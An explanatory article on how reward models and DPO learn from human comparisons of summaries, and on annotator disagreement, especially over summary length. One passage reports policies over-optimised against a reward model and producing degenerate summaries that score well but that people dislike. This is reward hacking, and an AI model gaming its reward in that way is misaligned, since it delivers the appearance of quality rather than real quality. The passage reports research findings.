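# Differing human preferences for summary length and how reward models represent them

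## How does a summariser learn from people's choices?

A summariser is a language model that takes a text and writes a shorter one. Developers train it partly on human preferences. They show people a text with two candidate summaries, ask which is better, and adjust the model to write more summaries like the ones people pick. People who compare the same two summaries often disagree, and one plausible reason is that some readers want more detail than others. The standard training method still fits a single measure of quality to everyone's choices.

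A Reddit post shows how easily two readers can disagree about a summary. A 20-year-old man writes that he has his first ever date tomorrow, with a girl he met at a festival a few days ago. They will cycle for half an hour to the beach, but the weather rules out swimming, and he asks for tips on what to bring and what to do. One summary has 21 words. It begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified", followed by his question. The other has 28 words. It begins "Going on my first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach", followed by the same request for tips, a note that he is nervous and excited, and a thank-you.

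A reader in a hurry could take the first, which has the beach, the nerves and the question. Someone who meant to give advice might want to know about the bicycles, and would take the second. (Length is not the only difference between them. "Terrified" is stronger than anything in the post, so a careful reader might also prefer the longer summary for its accuracy.)

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) includes both summaries. The man who wrote the post also wrote the shorter summary, and a model trained on human comparisons wrote the longer one. The OpenAI team drew on earlier experiments of the same kind, but most of the work described below builds on this paper, and its method became standard for later researchers.

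The researchers first train an ordinary language model to imitate the summaries that Reddit users added to their own posts. They then sample pairs of summaries from several sources, including the current model, and send them to annotators, the people who compare summaries for a dataset. For each pair, an annotator picks the better summary, and that choice is one comparison. Next, the researchers fit a reward model, which scores a summary of a given post, so that preferred summaries score higher. Finally, they train the policy, the language model that writes the summaries, to earn high scores. They can then collect new comparisons on the improved policy's summaries and repeat the process.

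Training on people's choices worked well enough that others adopted it. In 61% of comparisons, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those written by Reddit users. When the model was ten times that size but trained only by imitation, people preferred its summaries 43% of the time.

### From comparisons to scores

Stiennon's team built the reward model from a copy of the imitation-trained language model, with one extra layer on top that outputs a single number. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of summary $y$ of post $x$. Something has to connect these scores to choices, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

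$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left-hand side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

Suppose the longer beach summary scores 1.2 and the shorter one 0.7. The difference is 0.5, and $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.62, so the reward model predicts that the longer summary will win about 62% of comparisons, which is odds of about 1.65 to 1. A difference of zero gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Stiennon and colleagues interpreted their scores in the same way. The summaries they had filtered out of their data scored on average more than half a point lower, which they took to mean about 1.6 times less likely to win.

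Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the choices people made come out as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the summary the annotator chose and $y_l$ for the one they rejected, training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

averaged over all comparisons. If the annotator did choose the longer beach summary, the scores above give a loss of 0.47. If the annotator chose the shorter one, the same scores give 0.97, and training pushes the two scores towards each other and then past.

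The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two summaries of the same post. Adding 100 to the score of every summary of the beach post changes no prediction. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one post whose two summaries score 101 and 100 and another whose summaries score 1 and 0. Both pairs are in the right order, but the rejected summary of the first post scores 99 points higher than the chosen summary of the second, and that gap is meaningless. Researchers who want comparable scores have to add a convention. Stiennon's team shifted its scores so that the Reddit users' summaries averaged zero.

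Bradley–Terry also makes the strong assumption that each summary has a single score, so differences between scores add up. If A leads B by 0.5 and B leads C by 0.5, then A leads C by 1 and should win 73% of the time, even if nobody compared A with C. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule on 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare the answers of two language models. The rule failed systematically, and votes between two versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive, on the log-odds scale, as the scores implied.

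The same researchers then analysed the full 2020 release of summary comparisons, which had 177,467 comparisons after exclusions. For two summaries from the same policy, they estimated a multiplier of 1.17, but it fell to 1.02 when they fitted only the training portion, and their other checks did not support it either. It is therefore unclear whether the failure on Chatbot Arena carries over to summaries. Bakshi's team leaves this as a hypothesis, partly because the Arena scores a whole model across many prompts, while a reward model scores one answer to one prompt.

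### Training the policy, and holding it back

In the third step, the policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring summaries more likely. The reward model scores only complete summaries.

A policy that pursued the score alone would soon wander off. Stiennon's team therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

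$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy writes summary $y$ for post $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own summaries is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The team set $\beta$ to 0.05 in its main runs. At that value, the penalty for a summary that the policy has become 100 times as likely to write is 0.05 × ln 100, or about 0.23 points, so a gain of half a point in score still outweighs it.

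The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and keeps the summaries close to those used to fit the reward model, where its scores are meaningful. To test the effect of weakening it, the team trained a range of policies against an earlier reward model with weaker and weaker penalties. People liked the summaries better after light optimisation but less after heavier optimisation, and eventually the scores were negatively correlated with people's choices. One heavily optimised summary, of a post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics, began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and continued in the same style for several lines. The summary of a post about a broken fridge used nearly the same words, but referred to a landlord instead of a "dude".

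The third step amplifies any preference for detail or brevity in the scores, pushing the policy as far in that direction as the penalty allows.

### Direct preference optimisation

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is slow and often unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that skips both steps and trains the policy directly on the comparisons, using a short piece of algebra.

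For any reward $r$, the policy that does best under the penalised objective has a known form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words, take the starting model and make each summary more or less likely according to its reward. $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for post $x$ add up to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, since it sums over every possible summary. But the equation also runs backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

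$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same post. The awkward term is the same for both summaries and cancels. Write $\hat r(x,y)$ for what remains, which is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the starting model's. Putting $\hat r$ into the reward model loss in place of $r$ yields the DPO loss:

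$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The quantity $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. A policy trained this way is its own reward model, because the reward for a summary can be calculated from how much more likely training has made it. With $\beta$ = 0.1 and the earlier gap of 0.5 between the two beach summaries, the longer summary's probability has to rise by a factor of $e^5$, about 148, if the shorter one's stays the same. Over a summary of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), that is an increase of about 18% per token.

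Rafailov's team tried DPO on the 2020 summary comparisons. With the language model GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat the Reddit users' own about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. When human judges compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summaries in 58% of cases. Under a plain prompt, GPT-4 chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so the team switched to a prompt that also asked which summary was more concise.

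The implicit reward behaves somewhat differently from a separate reward model. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds from the same language models, with the same data and loss. The implicit ones relied more on the specific tokens in an answer and tended to rank paraphrased or translated answers less accurately, but they did as well or better when the subject matter changed. Developers use both approaches. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect a model's training data, describes current training recipes as typically combining imitation, DPO and reinforcement learning.

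### Who made the choice

Neither loss has a term for the annotator. Each comparison consists only of a post, a chosen summary and a rejected summary. If one annotator picks the longer beach summary and another picks the shorter, the training data contain two contradictory records and don't show that different people made the choices.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, write out the assumption behind this and name it preference uniformity. For every annotator $u$,

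$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, u) = P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$$

so that knowing who is choosing tells you nothing about the choice. They find this reasonable for matters such as factual accuracy and safety, where one hopes for a common standard, and doubtful for style. It also changes how one should read the 62% in the earlier example. That figure could describe people who each waver and lean slightly towards the longer summary. It could equally describe a crowd in which 62% always want the longer one and 38% never do. The Bradley–Terry formula gives both crowds the same score difference.

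Records of who made each choice often exist. The 2020 release identifies the annotator behind each comparison, and Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, used those identifiers to sort annotators into groups, with a reward model for each group. Xu's team used them to test reward models for individuals. Other 2026 papers use the same dataset without considering who made each choice. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) trains a variant of DPO on it after flipping 20 to 40% of the choices at random, and *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges* (2026) checks automatic judges against its human judgements. In other datasets, the identifiers may be permanently lost. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*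 (2026) addresses the case where many people with different preferences supplied the choices and there is no record of who supplied which.

A pooled reward model is trained on everyone's comparisons without regard to who made them. Its score is $r(x,y)$, as in all the formulas above. A personalised reward model's score, $r(x,y,u)$, also depends on the annotator $u$, so the longer beach summary can score 2 for one person and −1 for another. The loss has the same form, except that both scores also take $u$ as an input.

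A pluralistic reward model is any reward model built to represent more than one preference. The term includes personalised models and also sets of reward models for different segments of a population, which the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists. The same survey notes that a wholly separate model for each person is not feasible when each person has made few comparisons, so personalised methods build everyone's reward from shared parts. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) both describe another kind, which replaces the single score with a distribution of scores. A wide distribution can indicate that people disagree about a summary, but it does not identify who likes it and who does not.

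When the score depends on the person, it matters whose comparisons the model was trained on. Annotators whose comparisons were in the training data are called seen, and all others are unseen. A model can still be given some of an unseen annotator's comparisons after training. Xu and colleagues trained on 20 annotators from the 2020 release, with 100 or 150 comparisons each, then gave the trained model 50 comparisons from each of 20 other annotators and tested it on those annotators' remaining choices. Li and colleagues also allow for a person about whom the model has no information. For that person, their model relies on what the seen annotators have in common.

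## What does a preference dataset record when annotators disagree?

The 2020 release from Stiennon and colleagues stores each comparison as a separate record. Their guide to the files uses one about a car crash as an example. A driver who believes the other car was speeding asks on Reddit how to start an investigation under Dutch law. A trained policy wrote the first summary, which misreports the two or three metres the car slid as "2-3m damage to my car". The driver wrote the second, which asks how to get the damage investigated.

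The record starts with the post, its title and its subreddit, followed by the two summaries and the source of each, which can be a particular version of a model or the Reddit user. It also includes a note on each summary, where annotators wrote what they took it to mean before they saw the post. This annotator wrote "Unclear what happened" about the driver's own summary, but chose that summary after reading the post.

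The choice is recorded as 1, which means the second summary because numbering starts at zero. The record also includes a confidence of 8 on a 9-point scale. The scale runs from certainty that the first summary is better to certainty that the second is, with indifference in the middle, so an 8 is a fairly strong preference for the driver's version. Some training records lack this number. The remaining fields give the batch, the split (training or validation) and an alphanumeric ID for the annotator. No field shows whether the annotator chose based on accuracy, tone, length or something else.

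The number of such records is hard to establish because published counts differ. Stiennon and colleagues report 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries, and their table of training data for the final reward model adds up to about 64,700. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, counted 92,858 records in the training split alone. Bakshi and colleagues kept 84,625 more from the validation splits, of which 2,284 concern news articles. The validation records are mostly later evaluations, which the 64,832 figure excludes. The surplus in the training split is harder to explain. It includes 5,614 comparisons between two summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter imitation-trained model, a kind of pair that is missing from the original table. Other kinds are in the table but are more numerous in the released split. For example, the table has 5,404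 comparisons between Reddit users' summaries and those of the earliest model, while the released split has 7,947.

### One answer per pair

Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per pair of summaries, to get as many labels as possible for their money. To check how far annotators agreed, they drew 10 to 20% of each annotator's questions from a shared pool of pairs. Disagreement is directly visible only on pairs that more than one person judged. If only one person judged the two car-crash summaries, we can't tell from the files whether the next person would have agreed.

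An individual annotator's tendencies are easier to recover because they show up across different pairs. Suppose one annotator picks the more detailed summary in 300 of 500 comparisons and another does so in 200 of 500, with no pair in common. The gap is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3, so chance alone would rarely produce it. With only 50 comparisons each, the standard error would be about 10 points, and the same gap would be much weaker evidence that the annotators differ.

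This works only if the two annotators saw similar pairs. Stiennon's team had no systematic plan for which models to sample from and chose what seemed best at the time, so an annotator who joined late judged different summaries from one who left early. The batch and source fields make it possible to compare annotators on pairs from the same batch and sources. It also helps that the same summary can appear in several pairs. Bakshi and colleagues had about eight comparisons per post, so they could estimate a summary's quality from all the comparisons that included it.

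### How often people agree

The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two people choose the same summary. Random choice would give 50%. Stiennon and colleagues published several rates, which differ in who made the choices and which summaries they compared. The margins are one standard error.

| Who | Which pairs | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators | Training data | 72% |
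| Annotator and researcher | Training data, weighted by each annotator's volume | 73% ± 3% |
| Annotator and researcher | Two summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter imitation-trained model | 77% ± 2% |
| Two researchers | Two summaries from the same 1.3-billion-parameter model | 73% ± 4% |
| Annotator and researcher | From the least proficient annotators on the hardest pairs to the most proficient on the easiest | About 65% to 85% |
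| Two researchers | From the hardest pairs to the easiest | About 65% to 80% |
| Two researchers | Pairs they had discussed with each other | About 95% |

The hardest pairs to compare each contained two varied samples from one policy trained by reinforcement learning. The easiest pairs each contained a sample from a model trained by imitation and the Reddit user's own summary.

Annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. The range from 65 to 85% reflects both annotator skill and the difficulty of the pair, so it does not measure how much people differ. All these figures exclude comparisons where either person was indifferent, which removes some of the closest comparisons and some of those most likely to produce disagreement.

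What does 72% mean? Suppose that every pair has a favourite and that each annotator picks it with probability $p$. Two annotators agree if both pick the favourite or neither does:

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Setting the agreement rate $A$ to 0.72 gives a $p$ of about 0.83. This could mean that annotators all want the same thing but make mistakes 17% of the time, or that they never make mistakes but 17% of them want something different from the rest. The same agreement rate could also arise if everyone recognizes the better summary on 44% of pairs and chooses at random on the other 56% because the summaries are so close. Agreement would then be 0.44 + 0.56/2 = 0.72.

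On pairs with enough repeated labels, Stiennon and colleagues also compared the most common choice of three annotators with a researcher's choice. They agreed 77% of the time, up from 72% for a single annotator. If people disagreed only because they chose at random between summaries of similar quality, the majority choice would be random on those pairs too, and agreement would stay at 72%. If they disagreed only because of slips, and researchers slipped as often as annotators, agreement would rise to about 78%. Fixed differences in taste would also give 78%, provided the researchers' tastes are distributed like the annotators'. Random choices on close pairs therefore cannot be the whole explanation, but we can't tell from this result whether the rest is error or taste.

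### Error

Annotators sometimes disagree because they misread a post, lose concentration or click on the wrong side. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classes this disagreement as noise, along with disagreement caused by unclear guidelines, and expects researchers to remove most of it by fixing the mistakes or the instructions. It reserves the word "signal" for disagreement on tasks that require people to draw on their own beliefs and experience.

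*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models inattention as a coin toss. An annotator judges a pair carefully with probability $\eta$ and otherwise answers at random. If careful annotators would choose the first summary with probability $p$, the chance of seeing that choice is

$$\eta p + \frac{1-\eta}{2}$$

With $\eta$ = 0.8 and $p$ = 0.9, this comes to 0.82. This kind of inattention pulls every pair towards 50% but never reverses which summary is more popular.

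The 2026 reanalysis of the summary data includes a similar allowance for each annotator. Bakshi and colleagues give summaries $a$ and $b$ qualities $u_a$ and $u_b$, and give annotator $w$ a sensitivity $e^{\omega_w}$. The annotator then prefers $a$, the summary shown first, with probability

$$\sigma\big(e^{\omega_w}\,k\,(u_a-u_b)+c\big)$$

where $k$ is the multiplier for the kind of pair and $c$ allows for a habit of favouring whichever summary comes first. Leave $k$ at 1 and $c$ at 0, and take a quality gap of 0.5. An annotator with a sensitivity of 1 chooses the better summary 62% of the time. At a sensitivity of 2 the figure is 73%, and at one half it is 56%. The team needed these sensitivities to estimate $k$ fairly, and does not report how widely they vary.

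Both models assume that there is one right order and that annotators differ only in how reliably they find it. Sensitivity is always positive, so this model cannot represent someone who consistently prefers the worse summary. If one annotator consistently likes brevity and the others mostly like detail, that annotator will disagree with the majority on many pairs. The model can only account for this with a sensitivity near zero, which is also how it represents a careless annotator.

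*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates reliability scores for the annotators in MultiPref, a dataset of chatbot answers in which four people judged every comparison. The average score is 0.646, and most annotators fall between 0.5 (no better than random) and 0.8. A few score below 0.4, which is worse than random. The paper attributes these low scores to unstable estimates, because the annotators had labelled so few examples. A low score can therefore reflect carelessness, unusual taste or too little data.

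The 95% agreement after discussion suggests that researchers often disagreed about summaries because one of them had missed something that a colleague could point out. But discussion also leads people to adopt each other's standards, and these researchers were working out a common standard at the time, so some of the agreement may reflect changed standards rather than corrected errors.

Some apparent errors also had good reasons. Annotators preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary, which surprised Stiennon's team, so they checked 143 of these judgements. In 20 of them, the annotator had favoured the opening sentences by three points or more. The annotators' explanations for these 20 made sense, because 13 of the human-written summaries left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article.

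The team also tried to clean the Reddit data by leaving out the annotators who agreed least with the researchers, but this did not improve the reward model. That suggests a few careless people did not cause most of the disagreement, although removing annotators also left less data to train on, which may have offset any benefit. Low-confidence comparisons were less useful than confident ones, but keeping them was still better than dropping them.

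### Summaries that are nearly equal

In some pairs, the two summaries are about equally good. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) found that annotators in the 2020 data split evenly, 11 to 11, over two summaries of a post about a road trip across the United States. Both summaries include the question of whether to revisit places from childhood or see new ones, and one adds a question about the best route. On another pair, about a woman dating a married man, all 22 annotators chose the same summary.

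Stiennon and colleagues collected their data in a way that made close pairs common. Huang and colleagues found that 47% of the comparisons in the released training split are between two summaries from the same model with the same settings. Such summaries tend to be similar in quality, although one can still turn out good and the other bad by chance.

The confidence scores also help identify close calls, which are harder for reward models to predict. The scale runs from a firm vote for the first summary at 1 to a firm vote for the second at 9, so accuracy should be highest at the ends. Huang and colleagues trained reward models of three sizes and checked how often each one predicted the annotator's choice on validation data. The largest was right 79.5% of the time at a score of 1 and 76.5% at 9, but only about 58% at 6 and 59% at 4. The researchers took a 1 to mean very low confidence and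 were puzzled by the high accuracy there.

But the number does not mean quite the same thing for every annotator. Stiennon's team calculated a separate threshold for each one, above which their choices should match the researchers' 80% of the time on average.

Bakshi and colleagues found two further signs that similar summaries are hard to judge. Annotators were less confident when comparing two summaries from the same model than the quality gap would predict. For a given quality gap, choices between model-written summaries were also less decisive when the summaries were closer in meaning.

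### Differences in taste

A bride-to-be is anxious about shopping for dresses because her mother left when she was 14. She is afraid she will cry and offend her future mother-in-law, who is coming along. She also has trouble with her bridal party. One summary of her post covers both the dresses and the bridal party, but describes her as unsure whether to try on dresses at all, which she never quite wrote. The other is entirely accurate, but mentions only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law. Four annotators chose the fuller summary and three chose the accurate one.

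Stiennon and colleagues chose this example to show the conflict between accuracy and coverage. Their instructions name six qualities of a good summary: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. Qualities higher on the list generally count for more, but there are no "hard and fast rules for trading off different dimensions". Annotators were supposed to learn how to make these trade-offs through practice and feedback. Two annotators could follow the instructions carefully, weigh accuracy and coverage differently, and disagree on every pair like this one.

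We can't tell from seven votes whether the annotators' preferences are stable. The three who chose the accurate summary may always put accuracy first, or they might choose differently next week. The road-trip votes are just as ambiguous, because we don't know whether the eleven who chose the fuller summary generally like more detail. The annotator identifiers let us check how the same people voted on other pairs. If those eleven also chose fuller summaries there, and the other eleven did not, the even split would look like a difference in taste.

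People may also have no settled preference to record. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes stable preferences, weak preferences that depend on the context, and answers people give only because someone asked. All three produce a valid record, since an annotator with no opinion about the bride's summaries still has to give an answer. A confidence rating near the middle of the scale might reveal that lack of opinion.

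### Asking the same person twice

The simplest way to tell whether annotators have different tastes or are just inconsistent is to show the same person the same pair again later. The agreement rates that Stiennon and colleagues published all compare different people. To check for changes over time, they did include one kind of comparison in most batches, between a summary from an imitation-trained model and one written by a Reddit user. The share of choices for each side stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the group's preferences were stable, but individuals could have changed their minds in both directions without moving the average.

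The best available figure for how often people repeat their own preferences comes from chatbot answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one of them written with access to stored facts about the participant. Three days later, ten people returned and between them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 (68%). The rate was 73.9% for pairs where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The researchers had selected pairs that differed substantially, so near-identical answers are unlikely to explain the changes.

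The 68% comes from 75 comparisons, so its margin of error runs from about 57% to 79%, and ten people are too few to generalize from. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, which would count as a change, so random answers would match less than half the time. The task was also different, so the 68% is not directly comparable to the 72% for pairs of annotators judging summaries.

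Even if the figure for summaries were also 68%, annotators could still differ strongly in taste. Someone who picks their favourite 80% of the time repeats a choice 68% of the time, by the formula used earlier. If two such people, one who leans towards detail and one who leans towards brevity, judged a pair that differed only in that respect, each would agree with their own earlier choice 68% of the time but with the other person only 32% of the time. The gap between those two rates is the evidence for a difference in taste. Measuring it requires showing the same pair to the same person more than once and also to different people, and researchers rarely pay for either.

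### Training on pairs that divide people

Gooding and Mansoor tested how annotator disagreement affects a reward model. From the pairs in the 2020 data with more than one annotator, they built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each. The first contained the pairs with the highest agreement and the second those with the lowest, and for both they favored pairs that many people had judged. The third reproduced the spread of agreement in the original data, and the fourth was a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested all four on 1,267 other comparisons.

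The model trained on the full spread of agreement was the most accurate and improved fastest, while the low-agreement model was clearly the worst. The researchers also compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The high-agreement model did best on factual consistency (0.75, against 0.35 for the full-spread model). The full-spread model did better than the high-agreement model on coherence (0.54 against 0.35) and on relevance, meaning the selection of important content (0.74 against 0.51). The low-agreement model's four correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.29.

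When the researchers used the reward models to train small summarisers, the reward model trained on the spread again led to the best results and the low-agreement one to the worst. They scored the summaries by word overlap with the Reddit users' own, which is a crude guide to quality.

Gooding and Mansoor explain the pattern mainly by differences in quality within each pair. Large differences produce agreement, but a model may learn only superficial lessons from them, so Gooding and Mansoor recommend a mixture of easy and hard pairs. The benefit of deliberate mixing is hard to judge because the random sample turned out to be similar to the one with the full spread, although the weakness of the low-agreement set is much clearer.

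These were all pooled reward models. For such a model, an 11-to-11 vote on the road-trip summaries means only that the two should score about the same, and it can learn very little from 2,000 pairs like that. A personalised reward model could learn more from them because, if differences in taste caused the split, evenly split pairs are the most useful for finding out which annotators share a taste.

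## Do people differ over how long a summary should be?

An even vote like the one on the road-trip summaries might reflect a disagreement about length, with some annotators wanting the extra question and others wanting fewer words. But most of the published evidence is about whether annotators choose the longer summary on average, which they could do even if they all had the same preference.

Imagine three teams of three annotators, where each annotator compares 100 pairs of summaries. The table shows how often each annotator might choose the longer summary.

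| | First annotator | Second annotator | Third annotator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Team B | 90 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Team C | 80 | 50 | 20 | 50 |

Team A's members all favour longer summaries to the same degree. Team B has the same average preference, but at least one member usually prefers the shorter summary. Team C has no average preference, but its members differ as widely as Team B's. A pooled reward model can learn the average preference, which in Team A is also every member's preference. Knowing who is choosing would help only in Teams B and C.

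### The average preference for longer summaries

Stiennon and colleagues tried to limit the effect of length by keeping only Reddit posts whose writers had summarized them in 24 to 48 tokens, and by asking their models for summaries of fewer than 48 tokens. Within that range, the models trained on human feedback still learned to write longer summaries than the Reddit users had, because annotators preferred longer ones. Length alone might therefore explain some of the models' success.

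To find out how much, the team fitted a logistic regression to the comparisons. It can be written as

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\alpha_A - \alpha_B + \gamma \log\frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is a number for the policy (or person) that wrote each summary, $\ell$ is the summary's length and $\gamma$ is the weight on length. If the two lengths are equal, the logarithm is zero and the last term disappears. What remains is the length-controlled preference, an estimate of how often people would choose A's summaries over B's if both were equally long.

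After controlling for length, people preferred the feedback-trained models' summaries to the Reddit users' summaries about 5 percentage points less often. They still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time. Length also accounted for about a third of that model's advantage over the imitation-trained model of the same size.

A fall from 70% to 65% is a fall of 0.23 in log-odds. If, for illustration, the model's summaries were 20% longer than the users', $\gamma$ would be about 1.25. A summary twice as long as another by the same policy would then win about 70% of the time. Summaries of 24 to 48 tokens can differ in length by at most this factor of two.

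Most pairs are closer in length than that, and length is a poor guide to which summary annotators prefer. Stiennon's team tested the rule "choose the longer summary" on pairs in which both summaries came from the same policy, so that differences between policies could not affect the result. The rule matched annotators' choices 54% of the time for the 1.3-billion-parameter imitation-trained policy, 57% for the 6.7-billion one and 56% for the feedback-trained policy.

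The team's largest reward model seems to have favoured length slightly more than people did. On pairs from the larger imitation-trained policy, it chose the longer summary 60% of the time. In another test, annotators edited summaries to improve them, and different annotators compared the two versions without knowing which had been edited. When the edit made the summary longer, people and the reward model each preferred the edited version 89% of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time and the reward model only 66%.

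Annotators may also dislike very short summaries more than they like very long ones. *DecipherPref* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5,000 of the Reddit comparisons, using a Bradley–Terry model to estimate the strength of different summary features. These included four length groups, fluency and invented facts. Whenever a summary won, each of its features counted as beating each feature of the loser. The estimated strengths imply that the longest group would beat the shortest about 71% of the time but the second longest only 51% of the time. Neither of the two longest groups was among the seven strongest features. The strongest was having the same purpose as the post, such as asking for advice.

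The results for news are mixed. Hu and colleagues found a clearer preference for long summaries in news than on Reddit. In Stiennon and colleagues' news tests, annotators rated summaries from 1 to 7. Summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback-trained model averaged 175 characters, and their ratings rose by 0.87 points with each additional 100 characters. Human-written summaries averaged 314 characters, and their ratings rose by only 0.14 points with each additional 100.

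Length also explains much of the surprising popularity of an article's first three sentences as a summary. These averaged 475 characters and scored 6.23, while the human-written summaries scored 5.54. The regression predicts that the first three sentences would score 5.68 if they were 314 characters long, the same length as the human-written summaries.

By contrast, *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) found only weak correlations between length and preference, of 0.17 for CNN articles and 0.02 for BBC articles. Annotators chose the best and worst of three models' summaries. The CNN summaries had about three sentences and ranged from roughly 40 words for the shortest model to 68 for the longest. Annotators who chose the shortest model's summary as the worst often said it was too short and missed key points. The BBC summaries had one sentence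 each and ranged only from about 20 to 28 words, so there was less difference in length for people to disagree about.

The largest gap in length comes from a study of product-review summaries. Nath, Siledar and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Domain Knowledge for Efficient Reward Modeling in RLHF*, collected 940 comparisons, in which the preferred summaries averaged 85 words and the rejected ones 67. They attribute this to the extra details in the longer summaries, which seems likely, but there may also be a simpler explanation. The products came from a collection for which the team had asked a language model to write good, slightly bad and very bad summaries. Its example of a very bad summary has 26 words, against about 90 for the good one. If many comparisons used such summaries, annotators may have rejected bad ones that also happened to be short. The only three annotators were researchers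 who had worked on summarising reviews, so their choices may not be typical of shoppers.

### Length and coverage

A longer summary has room for more facts, such as the cycling in the longer beach summary. Someone who chooses it may want those facts without caring about the number of words. In the Reddit data, Hu and colleagues found that the shortest summaries tended to cover the least of the post. Stiennon and colleagues found that models with better coverage scores scored better overall, and that their feedback-trained models improved most in coverage.

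The regression attributes to $\gamma$ everything that usually comes with a longer summary, including useful information. The 5-point fall after controlling for length therefore includes some of the models' legitimate advantage from covering more of the post, as well as any advantage from wordiness, and the regression can't separate the two.

A cleaner test would add words but no information. Stiennon's team ran such a test on its reward models by comparing a post's title with the same title repeated twice. The 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the single title 85% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter model did so only 58% of the time. People would presumably choose the single title much more reliably. If so, their apparent preference for longer summaries mostly reflects a preference for detail.

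Two readers who dislike padding equally may want different amounts of detail, and their choices would then look like different preferences about length. The reader who wants less detail still needs a shorter summary, but adding words without adding detail would not help the other reader.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, dealt with the confound by asking annotators "how good is this summary, given that it is X words long?" They were training models to summarise whole novels by summarising passages and then summarising the summaries. Otherwise, if annotators liked longer summaries, the models would have learned to use all the space they had.

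In effect, each summary should make good use of its own length. A 200-token summary has to include enough to justify being twice as long as a 100-token one.

That helps measure quality, but it hides the preference that a personalised reward model would need. An annotator who likes short summaries must ignore that preference and judge a long summary by how well it uses its length. Someone else must then decide how long summaries should be. Wu's team aimed to shorten each text by a factor of 5 to 10, with upper limits between 128 and 384 tokens.

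### How much people differ

There is little evidence about how individuals differ in the summary length they prefer. *InstructPTS* (2023), one of the few studies to ask people directly about length, covers very short summaries of product titles in online shops. Annotators mostly preferred three to five words, but the best length varied by product, with five words for beauty products and two for furniture, as in "TV Stand". Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.51, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They evidently disagreed about some products, but we can't determine from this figure whether the same people consistently preferred shorter summaries.

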